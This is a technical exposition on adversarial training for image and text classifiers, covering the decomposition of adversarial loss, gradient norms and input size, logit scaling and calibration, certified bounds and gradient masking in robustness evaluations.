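Adversarial loss is clean loss plus adversarial variance, so the objective of adversarial training is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[V(x,y)\big].$$

Adversarial training minimises the sum of clean loss and the gap. A change in the weights that raises clean loss by 0.05 and cuts the gap by 0.08 lowers the total by 0.03, so training favours it. This objective differs from minimising the gap alone, because any model that ignores its input has a gap of zero.

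With a large enough budget, the sum can also be lowest for a model that ignores its input. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate this with a single input of 1 and a single weight. With a budget of 0.6, the adversarial loss keeps falling as a weight of the right sign grows. With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can push the input past zero and reverse its sign, so every nonzero weight does worse than a weight of zero. The best model then gives both classes a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.693 whatever the input and its gap is zero. They prove that every linear classifier has a budget beyond which this happens, and in their experiments some deep networks trained with large budgets also gave the same answer for every image.

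To first order, the penalty on the gap is a penalty on the gradient. The early form of adversarial training by Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the clean loss and the loss on attacked images, which amounts to the clean loss plus half the gap. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write this as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(x)+\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\big) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\rVert_*.$$

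Training on FGSM images therefore resembles adding a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient. Training on L2 attacks resembles double backpropagation, a 1991 method for improving accuracy on new data by penalising the gradient's L2 norm. In the linear model, the FGSM penalty is the L1 norm of the weights times the probability of the wrong class, so unlike an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, it fades once the model correctly classifies an input with a wide margin.

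A similar formula holds for an attacker who can shift the whole distribution of inputs. Mehrabi and colleagues take from earlier work on robust optimisation a quantity called the variation of the loss, and state that for small ε

$$\text{AR}(\theta) - \text{SR}(\theta) = \varepsilon\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert_*^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q} + O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The factor after ε is the variation of the loss, and $O(\varepsilon^2)$ is an error that shrinks at least as fast as ε². The exponent $q$ depends on how the budget limits the attacker. If every input has its own limit of ε, $q$ is 1 and the variation is the average gradient norm. If ε limits the root-mean-square distance across inputs, $q$ is 2 and the variation is the root-mean-square gradient norm. For two inputs with gradient norms of 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the root mean square is 1.41, so the attacker with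 the root-mean-square limit has the larger first-order gap.

In the linear regression described earlier, with a standard risk of 1 and $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2 = 0.5$, the first-order term is 1.0 and the second-order term is the remaining 0.25 of the gap. The formula requires a loss with a continuous gradient. That excludes the 0–1 loss and, strictly, networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

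### Gradient norms in trained networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the first-order account on CIFAR-10 by training a small convolutional network many times with different methods, varying the strength of each. The methods were gradient penalties with the L1 and L2 norms, training on one-step attacks, training on seven-step PGD attacks, and a penalty on differences between the gradients of the classes. The researchers then measured the average gradient norm and the share of images whose predicted class a PGD attack could change.

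This share depended almost entirely on the average gradient norm. Networks with the same norm were about equally vulnerable, however they were trained, and the relation had a similar shape under several other attacks. Gradient penalties and the matching forms of adversarial training gave nearly identical curves, as expected from the first-order formula. Training against one norm also helped against the other, because the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient rose and fell together.

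The test attack had a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the customary 8/255. A first-order estimate is most accurate when the budget is small, but it can be far too low even then. A related experiment used CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels and a budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range. The average slope between an image and its attacked version was about twice the slope at the image itself, so the first-order estimate was only about half the measured loss gap. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that this is why training on several-step attacks works better than training on one-step attacks.

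In later experiments with larger images and budgets, the gradient penalty fell further behind adversarial training as the budget grew. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin transformer, a more recent type of image classifier, on ImageNet with a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient and no attacked images. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 0.4 points below that of an adversarially trained network at a budget of 1/255, 1.2 points below at 2/255 and 4.5 points below at 4/255 (51.6% against 56.1%). The first-order account predicts this widening gap. However, the comparison at small budgets may favor the penalty, because the adversarial training always used a budget of 4/255.

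The penalty also worked best with smooth activation functions, the nonlinear functions a network applies between its layers. With ReLU, a ResNet-50 lost much of its clean accuracy and gained little robustness. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the penalty made the same network about as accurate and robust as adversarial training did. If the slope can jump, as it can with ReLU, a small slope at the image doesn't reliably predict the slope nearby.

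Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also compared published ImageNet models. The average L1 norm of the gradient was 50 to 100 times smaller in adversarially trained models than in standard models with the same architecture. Within each adversarially trained model, it was 7 to 11 times smaller on images that withstood a ten-step PGD attack than on images that did not.

Much of the slope that an attacker exploits may lie in a few directions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack in adversarial training with a penalty on a small set of directions. For a network with 784 inputs, seven directions accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations, compared with almost none for seven random directions. Adversarial training with multi-step attacks still performed substantially better than the penalty at large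 perturbation budgets.

### Why larger inputs are more vulnerable

An L-infinity attack can change every input value by up to $\varepsilon$, and each change adds to the loss. If an image has $d$ values and the slope of the loss with respect to each one has a typical size of $s$, the loss rises by about $\varepsilon d s$. For vulnerability to stay constant as images grow, $s$ would have to shrink in proportion to $1/d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that in newly initialised networks it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the first-order loss gap grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

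This happens because of how programmers set the initial weights. To keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer, they draw each weight at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit. A unit with $d$ inputs therefore has weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. Much smaller weights would reduce the gradients, but the signal would shrink toward zero in a deep network and training would fail.

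Depth does not change the result. Consider a network with $d$ inputs, one layer of $h$ ReLU units and a single output:

1. Each input value reaches the output by $h$ paths, one through each unit. The slope of the output with respect to that value is the sum, over the active paths, of the product of the two weights on the path.
2. The weights have variances of $2/d$ and $2/h$, and each ReLU unit is active half the time. The average square of one path's contribution is therefore $\tfrac{2}{d}\cdot\tfrac{2}{h}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{dh}$.
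3. The weights are independent with a mean of zero, so the products of different paths cancel on average. Adding up the $h$ paths gives an average squared slope of $2/d$.

The width $h$ cancels, leaving a typical slope proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The same cancellation occurs with any number of layers and, apart from small effects at the image borders, in convolutional networks. The theorem assumes that each ReLU is active half the time regardless of the weights, and that the weights have the stated mean and variance and are uncorrelated. The initial weights satisfy these conditions almost exactly, but training breaks them. The theorem also doesn't cover residual networks, which include the ResNets and WideResNets used in most robustness experiments.

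*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies random ReLU networks whose layers become narrower towards the output. It proves that for most inputs $x$, some perturbation of length about $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step along the gradient is enough to do this in random networks with two layers.

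*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extended this to convolutional networks. The argument combines a steep slope with local linearity. With high probability, the output has size at most some constant $a$, the gradient has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Moving that far against the gradient lowers a positive output by at least $\tfrac{2a}{C}\cdot\tfrac{2C}{3} = \tfrac{4a}{3}$, which is enough to make it negative. The proof applies only to networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

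To test whether the pattern survives training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The largest images have 64 times as many values as the originals, so the theorem predicts a gradient norm eight times as large. After standard training, the gradient's L1 norm on held-out images grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ and vulnerability rose with it, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened the trend and almost removed it at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

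Copied pixels add no information, and a network could undo the enlargement by averaging each block of copies. The extra vulnerability therefore came from what the networks learned and was not inherent in the task. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way for ImageNet photographs shrunk to different sizes. Adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better on the large versions of these photographs than on the small ones.

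Some details of the theory did not hold after training. The theory predicts that average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, sharply reduces gradients. Trained networks with average pooling were more robust than others, but their gradients were about ten times larger than predicted.

A much broader test supports the direction of the trend but not a fixed rate. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three image datasets, at sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an attacker needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. If the gap between class logits stayed the same, the $\sqrt{d}$ rule would predict a 39-fold fall in this figure between the smallest and largest images.

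For the most robust network at each size, the fall ranged from about 6-fold on photographs of food to more than 20-fold on identifying which AI system had generated an image. For networks with standard training, it ranged from 7-fold to 28-fold on the food photographs and from 8-fold to 132-fold on the generated images. The rate depends heavily on the architecture and the task.

A competing explanation attributes the vulnerability to how the data are distributed, but measurements of real images count against it. Several theorems show that if the images of each class spread smoothly through the space of all possible images, most of them must lie close to a class boundary, whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the volume each class occupied shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew, so real image classes do not spread out this way. With the volumes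 they measured, one such theorem did not guarantee that attacks would succeed. They leave open whether the trend in vulnerability comes mainly from network architecture or from some other interaction between the data and high-dimensional geometry.

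## How the loss gap relates to robust accuracy

With 0–1 loss, adversarial variance equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. With cross-entropy, a low adversarial loss guarantees a minimum robust accuracy, but a small gap alone does not. Multiplying a model's logits by a positive constant also changes the cross-entropy gap without changing any prediction.

### The exact case: 0–1 loss

The average 0–1 loss on unmodified inputs is the clean error, which is one minus clean accuracy. On attacked inputs it is the robust error, one minus robust accuracy. Subtracting one from the other gives

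$$V_{0\text{–}1} = (1 - \text{robust accuracy}) - (1 - \text{clean accuracy}) = \text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}.$$

The first-place model on RobustBench, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, has a gap of 0.1997. The 2018 model with PGD adversarial training has a gap of 0.4310, and the model with standard training has a gap of 0.9478.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call this gap the boundary error. It is the probability that a model classifies an input correctly but that the input lies within ε of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They call the clean error the natural error, and write

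$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The first-place model has a robust error of 26.29%, which is the sum of its natural error of 6.32% and its boundary error of 19.97%. An input that the model gets wrong before the attack counts only towards the natural error, so no input is counted twice.

### A bound for cross-entropy

Cross-entropy has no such identity, but it does give an upper limit on robust error:

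1. Suppose some perturbation within the budget makes the model misclassify an input. At that point another class is at least as probable as the true class. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so the true class has a probability of at most one half.
2. The cross-entropy loss there is at least $-\log\tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2$, or about 0.693. The highest loss within the budget is therefore at least 0.693 too.
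3. For every other input, the highest loss is at least zero. The average adversarial loss is therefore at least ln 2 times the robust error.

Adversarial loss is clean loss plus adversarial variance, so

$$\text{robust error} \le \frac{\text{clean loss} + V}{\ln 2}.$$

A model with a clean loss of 0.20 and a gap of 0.10 has a robust error of at most 0.30/0.693, or 43%, so its robust accuracy is at least 57%. If the clean loss were 0.60 and the gap still 0.10, the upper limit on robust error would be just over 100%, which guarantees nothing. A low clean loss alone doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy either, because the gap can be large. The bound also requires the exact gap, because a real attack can underestimate it and make the limit too low.

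Once the adversarial loss exceeds 0.693, the bound is consistent with any robust accuracy. With ten classes, a correct prediction can have a loss of up to 2.303, because the true class can be the most probable with a probability just over 0.1. A wrong prediction can have a loss as low as 0.693. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses this overlap to show how an attack on cross-entropy can go wrong. Suppose one perturbation lowers the true-class probability to 0.11 and leaves no other class above 0.10, while another lowers it to 0.49 and gives one other class 0.51. The losses are 2.21 and 0.71, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation, even though only the second makes the prediction wrong.

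Zhang, Xing and colleagues derived a different bound, for two classes, that limits the two parts of the robust error separately. Their loss φ has to be at least 1 for every wrong prediction, and logistic loss meets this condition after division by ln 2. They turned the bound into a training method called TRADES. With $f(x)$ for a score whose sign is the prediction, and $x'$ for the attacked input, TRADES minimises

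$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The second term is large when an attack can reverse the sign of the score. It resembles a penalty on the loss gap, but it compares the attacked score with the model's own clean score and ignores the true class. The constant λ balances the two terms. In 2019, TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy, compared with at most about 47% for a group of earlier defences.

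### A zero gap with chance accuracy

A smaller gap does not always mean a more robust model. A constant model, which ignores its input, has a gap of zero, the smallest possible, but its clean and robust accuracy are both 10% on the CIFAR-10 test set, which has equal numbers of images in each class. The first-place RobustBench model has a much larger gap and a robust accuracy seven times as high. The ln 2 bound does not imply that the constant model is robust, because that model's clean loss is at least 2.303.

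A constant model can still be the best one under attack, as with the linear classifiers and large budgets described earlier. In an example by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates from one interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that follows this pattern exactly makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can make it misclassify all of them. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and this robust error of 50% is the lowest possible.

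### The same predictions with a different gap

A second way to shrink the gap is to scale down the logits. Take the linear two-class model again, in which an attack lowers every margin by a fixed amount, here 1. One input has a margin of 2 and the other a margin of 0.5. The attack lowers these to 1 and −0.5, so the model classifies both inputs correctly before the attack and only one after it. Multiplying the logits by a constant rescales every margin without changing its sign, so both accuracies stay the same while the losses change:

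| Logits multiplied by | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Loss gap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.048 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.301 | 0.644 | 0.343 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.003 | 2.503 | 2.500 | 100% | 50% |

The gap is 52 times as large in the last row as in the first. At the largest scale, almost all of the gap comes from the input whose class changes, because the model is very confident in its wrong answer.

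Rescaling logits can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose another model, with its logits unscaled, has a margin of 2 on both inputs. It withstands the attack on both, so its robust accuracy is 100%, and its gap is 0.186. The model in the first row has a smaller gap, 0.048, but a robust accuracy of 50%.

Logit scale differs between real networks too, and systematically with the training method. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, compared ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Standard training gave 94.5% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 74.0% and 41.5%. The adversarially trained networks had much smaller maximum logits and a smaller difference between the largest and second-largest logits, which was often close to zero and rarely above five.

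Part of the difference in loss gap between the two kinds of network may therefore come from scale. It cannot all come from scale, because rescaling alone could not have raised robust accuracy from 0% to 41.5%. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) separates the two effects with a linear approximation. The smallest L-infinity perturbation that changes a prediction is roughly

$$\frac{\text{true-class logit} - \text{rival logit}}{\lVert\text{gradient of that difference}\rVert_1}.$$

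Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of logit differences to gradients, because it multiplies both by the same factor. Adversarial training reduced both, but it reduced the gradients far more, so the ratio rose.

### When test loss rises and test error falls

Cross-entropy can also rise during training while accuracy improves. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their networks' test error fell throughout training, while cross-entropy on the same test images rose from about epoch 40. They warned against treating an increase in loss after an attack as a substitute for a fall in accuracy.

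*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports the same thing in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss was rising. A network that classifies almost every training image correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. It then becomes more confident on test images too, including those it gets wrong.

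A two-class example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model classifies 71 of 100 test images correctly with a margin of 3, and the other 29 wrongly with a margin of −1. Its average loss is 0.415. After more training it classifies 73 correctly, but the margins have doubled to 6 for correct images and −2 for wrong ones. The error rate has fallen by two percentage points, yet the average loss has risen to 0.576.

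For linear models, there is a theoretical explanation for why the extra training can help. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when logistic regression is trained on data that a linear model can classify perfectly, gradient descent slowly turns the weights towards the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. This continues long after the training error reaches zero, even if the loss on held-out data is increasing.

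In the networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained, growing confidence did not fully explain the rise in cross-entropy, because the share of images whose class an attack could change rose with it. The last few points of test accuracy came with much steeper gradients and a real loss of robustness, so in this case the rising loss was a better indicator of vulnerability than the falling test error.

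### Miscalibration and apparent robustness

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies, and an underconfident model more often. Scaling up the logits raises a model's confidence, and scaling them down lowers it.

In the table above, greater confidence raised the loss gap. Those figures assume that the attacker finds the worst perturbation, but with extreme confidence a real attack may find no perturbation that raises the loss. Suppose the logits in the example are multiplied by 1,000. The exact average gap is then 250. On the input with an original margin of 0.5, the slope of the loss is proportional to $e^{-500}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. A gradient attack that starts from the original input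 has no direction to follow and leaves both inputs unchanged, so the measured gap is 0 and the measured robust accuracy is 100%.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem with a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero for almost every input value, which made PGD ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant, the gradients became usable again and robust accuracy under PGD was much lower.

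In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in text classifiers, where attacks replace words or characters. They trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then scaled its logits until its average confidence was 99.98%. Its clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy under three of the four attacks roughly tripled. They then let the attacker undo the scaling by searching for adversarial examples on a calibrated copy of the model and trying them on the overconfident model.

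| Attack | Original model | Overconfident model | Overconfident model, attacker uses calibrated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE (words) | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| TextFooler (words) | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS (words) | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

Nearly all the apparent robustness disappeared. This was bound to be possible, because the overconfident model makes the same predictions as the original.

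Developers can also create the effect by accident. One adversarial training method normalised gradients during training, which pushed the model's confidence in every answer close to 100%. The model's accuracy under the PWWS attack was 61.07%, but it fell to 23.08% when the attacker calibrated the temperature first. Raina and colleagues advise calibrating the temperature in every robustness evaluation. Their tests covered several text classifiers but no large generative models.

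Later work on images reported even larger gains. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with the logits divided by a constant, the temperature, and tested them without the division. A network trained at a temperature of 100 had an accuracy of 95.05% on clean images and 94.29% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 0% under attack for a network trained at the usual temperature of 1. The 94.29% is 20 points above the RobustBench record, even though the network had no adversarial training.

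The result almost certainly reflects a failed attack. Dividing by 100 during training encourages the network to produce much larger logits, which remain when the division is removed. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on differences between logits, the same network's accuracy was 37.32%. Even that probably overstates its robustness, since the attack left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy, and AutoAttack reduces a comparable standard network to 0%. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not withstand targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class.

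Training at a high temperature may still bring some real benefit. Raina and colleagues trained their text classifiers at a temperature of 200 and let the attacker calibrate before each attack. Accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 21.36% to 31.49%, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

### Correcting for scale

Evaluators usually calibrate a trained model with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant $T$ chosen to minimise clean loss on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 corrects overconfidence, and a $T$ below 1 corrects underconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged and removes a major source of confusion when comparing the calibration of different models. The evaluator can then measure the loss gap on the rescaled model.

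In the example with margins of 2 and 0.5, temperature scaling has no finite optimal scale, because a model that makes no errors can always lower its clean loss by becoming more confident. If we add a third input with a margin of −1, which the model misclassifies, the average clean loss is lowest when the original logits are multiplied by about 0.63. Calibration leads to this same scale whether the logits start at a scale of 0.1, 1 or 10, so the average gap is 0.315 in each case.

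Calibration by temperature scaling is likely to matter when comparing standard with adversarial training. According to *RobustBench*, most models trained to withstand L-infinity attacks are significantly underconfident, with a best temperature below 1. Calibration would therefore widen their loss gaps. Temperature scaling brought their calibration errors much closer to those of standard models, but a difference remained.

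A single temperature set by ordinary calibration also does not always remove an apparent gain in robustness. When Raina and colleagues made a model extremely underconfident, its accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack rose from 20.11% to 32.18%, and ordinary calibration lowered it only to 31.52%. Accuracy fell to 21.98% only when they searched directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best.

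Another remedy is to replace cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on scale. Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) for this purpose:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is the true one, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. If an attack changes the logits to 3.5, 4 and 1, the loss becomes 0.5/3, or 0.167, and the gap is 0.667. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes neither the losses nor the gap. Unlike cross-entropy, the DLR loss has a fixed relation to accuracy, because it is positive only when the prediction is wrong.

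The attacker can also rescale the logits and keep cross-entropy as the loss. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that divides the logits by their margin to reduce rounding errors. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (November 2026) tested networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD and a scaled version.

Some measures of robustness avoid the problem because they divide a margin by a measure of sensitivity. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, use networks with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how far the logits can move for each unit of L2 distance in the input. If such a network classifies an input correctly with a margin $M$ between the top two logits, no perturbation shorter than

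$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the prediction. Dividing the logits by a temperature divides $M$ and $L$ equally and leaves $R$ the same. Temperature scaling can therefore correct a model's confidence but cannot make it more robust. For that, training has to restrict $L$ itself.

None of these corrections fixes the problem of the constant classifier, whose gap is zero at any temperature and whose DLR loss never changes under attack. The simplest safeguard is to report the loss gap with clean and robust accuracy, both of which would be 10% for such a model on CIFAR-10. The two accuracies also help identify models that make the same predictions despite having different gaps, as in the rescaling example. Reporting clean loss is useful too, because the ln 2 bound depends on it.

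### Vulnerability that accuracy does not show

Robust accuracy measures only whether predictions stay correct under attack, not how close they come to failing. Suppose two models each classify an input with a margin of 2, and an attack lowers the margin to 1 in the first model and 0.1 in the second. Both models remain correct, so each has a robust accuracy of 100%, but their loss gaps are 0.186 and 0.517. If the models are linear, the margin falls in proportion to the attack budget, so a budget 10% larger would make the second model fail, while the first could withstand almost twice the original budget.

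The loss gap also includes changes in loss on inputs that the model already gets wrong. The misclassified input in the earlier linear example had a cross-entropy gap of 0.922, but it would add nothing to the fall in accuracy. Including such inputs is useful for measuring how sensitive the outputs are, but a model can then have a larger gap just because it makes more errors on clean inputs. Averaging only over correctly classified inputs removes this effect.

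*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares two adversarially trained models whose loss rose by nearly the same amount during a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1. Their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed by almost 60 points. The training budgets explain much of this difference, since one model had trained at 0.1 and the other at 0.2. The comparison shows that a loss gap measured at one budget can be a poor guide to robust accuracy at a larger one, but not that the two measures conflict under the same attack.

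Changes in margin can reveal fragility that accuracy misses, if the evaluator looks at the right part of the change. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a linear classifier on top, using PGD attacks of 10 and 200 steps. One network, a ViT-B/16, still got 60.1% of its originally correct images right after 10 steps, but only 8.4% after 200. Another network's accuracy fell by only 2 points between the two attacks. The researchers wanted to predict these declines from the 10-step attack alone.

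Accuracy under the 10-step attack did not predict the later decline. Their rank correlation was −0.006, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A quantity called drift had a correlation of 0.811 with the decline. Drift is the extra fall in margin that the 10-step attack achieves beyond a one-step attack, divided by the fall that the first-order estimate predicts. The division removes the effect of logit scale, and without it the correlation was 0.580.

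The total fall in margin under the 10-step attack, divided in the same way, is the closest counterpart here to a loss gap. Its correlation with the later decline was −0.013, no better than that of accuracy. Two networks can have the same total fall even if the margin in one falls almost exactly as the slope at the image predicts, while in the other the one-step attack falls short and the later steps make up the difference by following a curved path. Huang and colleagues found that networks of the second kind tended to lose much more accuracy when the attack continued.

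## How the choice of attack changes the measured gap

The measured loss gap depends on the attack as well as the model. A small gap can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack missed the worst perturbations.

### Lower and upper bounds

Deep networks have no exact formula for the worst perturbation, as Kanai and colleagues point out, so evaluators have to search for it. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) note in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that a gradient attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss. Running several attacks and keeping the highest loss for each input can only improve the bound.

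Certification methods approach the maximum from above. They compute a value $U(x)$ that the loss provably cannot exceed anywhere within the budget, so that

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{adv}}) - \mathcal{L}(x) \;\le\; V(x,y) \;\le\; U(x) - \mathcal{L}(x).$$

One such method uses interval arithmetic. It starts with the range of values each input can take and computes the range of each unit, layer by layer, up to the logits. The lower bound on the true class's logit and the upper bounds on the other logits then give $U(x)$.

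A tiny two-class network with one input and two ReLU units shows how far apart the two bounds can be. Its margin is

$$m(x) = \text{ReLU}(x+1) - \text{ReLU}(x) + 1.$$

Suppose the input is 0.5 and the budget is 1.5, so $x$ can range from −1 to 2. The margin is 2 for every $x$ above zero and falls to 1 at $x = -1$. The loss therefore rises from 0.127 to at most 0.313, and the exact gap is 0.186.

- **Lower bound:** A gradient attack that starts at 0.5 finds a slope of zero and never moves. It measures a gap of 0, however many steps it takes.
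- **Upper bound:** The first unit ranges from 0 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2, so interval arithmetic gives a margin of at least 0 − 2 + 1 = −1. The loss is then at most 1.313 and the gap at most 1.186. This is too high because the first unit reaches 0 only at $x = -1$ and the second reaches 2 only at $x = 2$.

Random restarts improve the lower bound. A random starting point has a one in three chance of falling below zero, where the slope leads the attack to the exact maximum, so the chance that ten restarts all fail is 1.7%.

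For networks with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, such as those of Chiron and colleagues, an L2 attack can shrink the difference between the true-class logit and any other by at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. This gives

$$U(x) = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y} e^{\,z_j - z_y + \sqrt{2}L\varepsilon}\Big).$$

With two classes, a margin of 2 and $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon = 1.5$, the gap is at most 0.347. If PGD finds a gap of 0.186, the exact gap lies between 0.186 and 0.347. Interval bounds usually get looser with each layer, so they may be too high to be useful for a large network that was not trained for certification.

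### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a harmful perturbation exists but the gradient does not lead the attack to it, as at $x = 0.5$ in the tiny network. Gradients can also mislead an attack because they are random or the loss surface is rough. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, tested six published defences with rough loss surfaces. They modified PGD to average the gradients at several random points around the current image, which smooths the surface. They also tried an attack that estimates slopes from the model's outputs instead of using its gradients. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three of the defences.

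| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps | Gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 20.5% | 18.2% | 63.7% |
| k-Winner Takes All | 58.0% | 48.2% | 30.7% | 70.2% |
| Weight-Covariance Alignment | 61.7% | 58.6% | 37.6% | 70.9% |

Running the attack for more steps exposed most of Learn2Perturb's weakness but hardly affected Weight-Covariance Alignment. The latter lost another 21 points when the attack smoothed the loss.

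The gradient-free attack was weaker than ten-step PGD against all six rough defences. Evaluators often use such attacks to check for masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), for example, compares PGD with a gradient-free attack called SPSA and treats a weaker SPSA as a sign that there is no masking. One type of kernel model failed this check, but all six rough defences would have passed it. If a gradient-free attack beats PGD, that is strong evidence of masking, but the reverse result does not rule masking out.

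Masking can also appear in undefended models. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. A ResNet-20's predictions became so confident that the gradient of cross-entropy rounded to zero, as in the earlier example with extreme logits. In one test, this happened at the first PGD step on all 1,000 bubble images. Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem by replacing cross-entropy with a two-class version of the DLR loss.

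Some models kept a robust accuracy above zero even when the attacker could change the image without limit, which revealed gradient masking. Raising the budget is therefore a useful check. If the measured gap shrinks as the budget grows, the attack has failed. *Keep It Real* (2025) applies this check to models that compress images to remove perturbations. With a large budget and 400 PGD steps, every model failed except one. The attack worked about as well when random noise replaced that model's gradient, which showed that the gradient carried almost no useful information.

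Another warning sign is when a transfer attack, which uses perturbations made on a different model, works better than an attack with full access to the weights. *Fluently Lying* (2026) calls this the primary signature of masked gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) reviews the literature and finds that no single test is enough for every kind of system.

### Catastrophic overfitting

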